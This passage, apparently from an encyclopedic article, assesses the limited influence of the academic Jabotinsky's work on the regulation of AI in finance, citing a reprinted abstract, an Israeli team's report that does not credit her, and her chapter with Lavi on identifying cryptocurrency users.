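There is little evidence that her ideas have influenced the regulation of AI in finance. The Living Library, a website about innovation in governance, reprinted the abstract of the nudge article, and one reader praised the *Bartz* post in a comment. The foreword to the Israeli team's report thanks four Tel Aviv University researchers for the academic study that led to the team's creation, and Jabotinsky is not one of them. The report's discussion of regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under relaxed rules, cites Ruth Plato-Shinar, who also wrote the chapter on AI and credit in *Studies on Regulation* with Maayan Perel. Jabotinsky and Lavi's chapter in that Israeli volume is about identifying the users of cryptocurrencies.
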